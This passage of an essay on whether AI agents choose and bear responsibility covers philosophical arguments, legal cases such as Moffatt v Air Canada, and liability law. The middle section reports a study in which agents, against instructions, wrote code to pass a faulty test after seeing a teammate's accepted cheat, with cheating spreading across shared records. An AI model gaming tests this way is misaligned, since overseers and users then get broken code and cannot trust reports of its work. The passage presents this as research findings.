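5. They therefore lack this kind of free will and cannot be morally responsible.

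Keshet explains step 2 by comparing a person with a thermometer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if the yard is empty, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22° is only malfunctioning, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet calls the person's kind of meaning intrinsic intentionality and thinks language models have only the thermometer's kind.

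Martela and Keshet agree that randomness does not determine whether software has free will. Keshet writes that free will "is not equivalent to randomness or indeterminacy". Martela's three conditions for free will don't include randomness, and List, whose theory he uses, explicitly rejects unpredictability as a test. Neither argument would be affected if developers turned off random sampling.

Keshet and Martela disagree about whether successfully explaining a system as an agent is enough to make it one. Keshet replies to Dennett that the intentional stance helps us anticipate what a system will do but can't show that its beliefs mean anything to it. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela answers that we can never observe anything "from the inside", so we have to judge a system by how it behaves. If he is right, nobody could apply Keshet's test to other people either.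 But whether a system's beliefs mean anything to it could still matter even if we can't observe it, and many philosophers think it matters a great deal for blame.

Step 4 is the most doubtful part of Keshet's argument. He supports it by saying that models learn to predict the next token in human text and that sampling plays no part in training. Sampling played no part in training early language models, but developers now also train many models by having them generate answers and rewarding the good ones. In any case, describing a model as a set of statistical patterns doesn't rule out describing it as having goals, just as describing a brain in terms of neurons doesn't.

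Keshet also considers systems that generate several lines of reasoning and select one. He objects that a system that picks the most frequent answer does not recognise anything as a reason. This seems right for a system that counts answers, but less clearly right for an agent that lists the costs of two plans and picks the cheaper one because of the comparison. McCarthy would say this agent chooses. Keshet could accept that it compares the plans but deny that it commits itself to either. His argument is therefore stronger against holding language models responsible than against saying they choose in McCarthy's limited sense.

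### Stable goals and regular surprises

One of Keshet's examples is a model that says people ought to keep promises and later justifies breaking them, without trying to reconcile the two. If agents are often inconsistent in this way, their behaviour is harder to explain by stable goals.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) studies inconsistency by dividing models' errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from run to run. If the right answer is 0, a program that always answers 2 and one that answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half both have an average squared error of 4, but the first program's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The study found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned or acted for longer, and that smarter models were not reliably more consistent. It concludes that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks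 will probably not reflect any stable goal.

This is evidence against one explanation of surprising behaviour, that the agent was secretly pursuing something else. It doesn't show that agents have no goals when they succeed. A weak chess player also loses in a different way each game despite always trying to win.

Some unexpected behaviour is very regular. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail, and told them not to write code just to pass it. Only 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

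How surprising the behaviour is again depends on what the observer knows. Someone who had tested these agents only one at a time would be very surprised by the teams, but an observer who knew whether the record contained an accepted cheat could correctly predict what each agent would do about 95% of the time.

Vaid also tested why the agents cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents often wrote that the acceptance was their reason for copying, but Vaid warns that written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour, and puts more weight on the experiments that changed only the label. In one smaller model, Vaid also looked for an internal signal that cheating was permitted. The signal was scaled so that 0 was its level when an agent worked alone and 1 was its level after an agent was told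 that cheating was allowed. It averaged 0.49 in agents that saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 in those that saw the same cheat without a label.

These results suggest that the agents' behaviour depends partly on whether they represent cheating as permitted, which resembles having a reason more than a random draw does. But most agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, perhaps because the record contained working code. A simple program could follow the rule "copy whatever is marked as accepted" without comparing options, so responding to the label doesn't prove that the agents deliberated.

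The results do not reveal a lasting goal of cheating either. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and never copied one.

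Software can also pursue a goal without surprising anyone. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook discusses a video recommender that learns to maximise viewing time. He rates it high on goal-directedness, low on acting without a prompt and very low on reflecting on its goals. Because it has no body and doesn't move, people are unlikely to notice that it resembles an agent, even when it keeps them from doing what they had planned. Clocky, the runaway alarm clock, is easier to mistake for an agent, though it learns nothing about its owner.

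### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that he held people can be blamed for what a machine does only if they have some ability to predict and control it. Learning can take this ability away from the programmer, and the machine isn't a moral agent, which leaves a "responsibility gap". *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* says Matthias thought society had to accept such gaps or give up the machines.

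Matthias's argument starts from unpredictability but doesn't conclude that the machine chose anything, and it requires the premise that the machine can't be blamed. Someone who says that a software agent must be responsible because nobody could have predicted its behaviour is assuming that somebody always has to be responsible, which Matthias denied.

Blame also doesn't usually require predicting the particular event. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a shopping agent's tasks ends in a purchase its user didn't want. A company that runs a million tasks a day should expect about a hundred of these purchases daily, even though it can't predict which tasks will go wrong. If it does nothing, it can't excuse itself by saying that each purchase was a surprise. Vaid's results suggest that companies should also test agents together if they see one another's work, because such agents may fail together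 and separate tests could badly underestimate the risk.

This reply works for harms whose type and frequency someone could have discovered, but it is weaker when a new kind of harm appears despite careful testing. Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame in such a case. But that is also true of some accidents with ordinary machines, and somebody can still have a duty to pay for the damage.

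Other critics reject different parts of the argument. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions Daniel Tigard, who thinks there is no responsibility gap once the concepts are clear, and List, who has suggested that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm thinks we should usually see robots as collaborating with the people who start, supervise and manage what they do, rather than as acting independently of everyone. On his account, a driver who can't predict when a self-driving car will brake still decided to get in and chose the destination.

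People may also want to punish someone even if nobody deserves it. John Danaher calls this a retribution gap, and *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* notes his concern that it could lead to scapegoating. *Find the Gap* argues that the main problem is that blame can't hurt software and the people around the software are often shielded from blame. Predicting the software better would not solve that problem.

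### Courts and legislatures

Judges have had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make contracts with each other. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*. In 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left very few offers on the market. The exchange's software then forced some customers' accounts to buy ether, and B2C2's trading program sold it to them at ten bitcoins per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the program had too little market data. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

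Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, this argument could succeed only if B2C2 had known about the mistake, but no one at B2C2 had been involved in the trades. The majority reasoned that a deterministic program does only what its programmer set it up to do, so they looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He hadn't expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so B2C2 won. One judge dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

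Determinism seems to matter less than the majority's reasoning suggests. A language model with a fixed seed and carefully controlled arithmetic is deterministic too, but its programmer may have no idea what price it will offer. If B2C2's program had instead picked at random between two fallback prices, the court could easily have found out what the programmer knew about both. The court could use the programmer's knowledge because he had written the price into the program, which the developer of a language-model agent usually doesn't do.

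In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered whether software could be responsible instead of its owner. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this, held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Air Canada had given no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need to know this, or whether the answer was predictable, to decide the case.

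Legislators have begun to address the same defence. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. According to its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm the behaviour causes.

California passed a more direct rule, AB 316, in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation and about whether the harm was foreseeable. A company whose agent makes a ruinous purchase could therefore argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, but not that the agent was responsible because it acted by itself.
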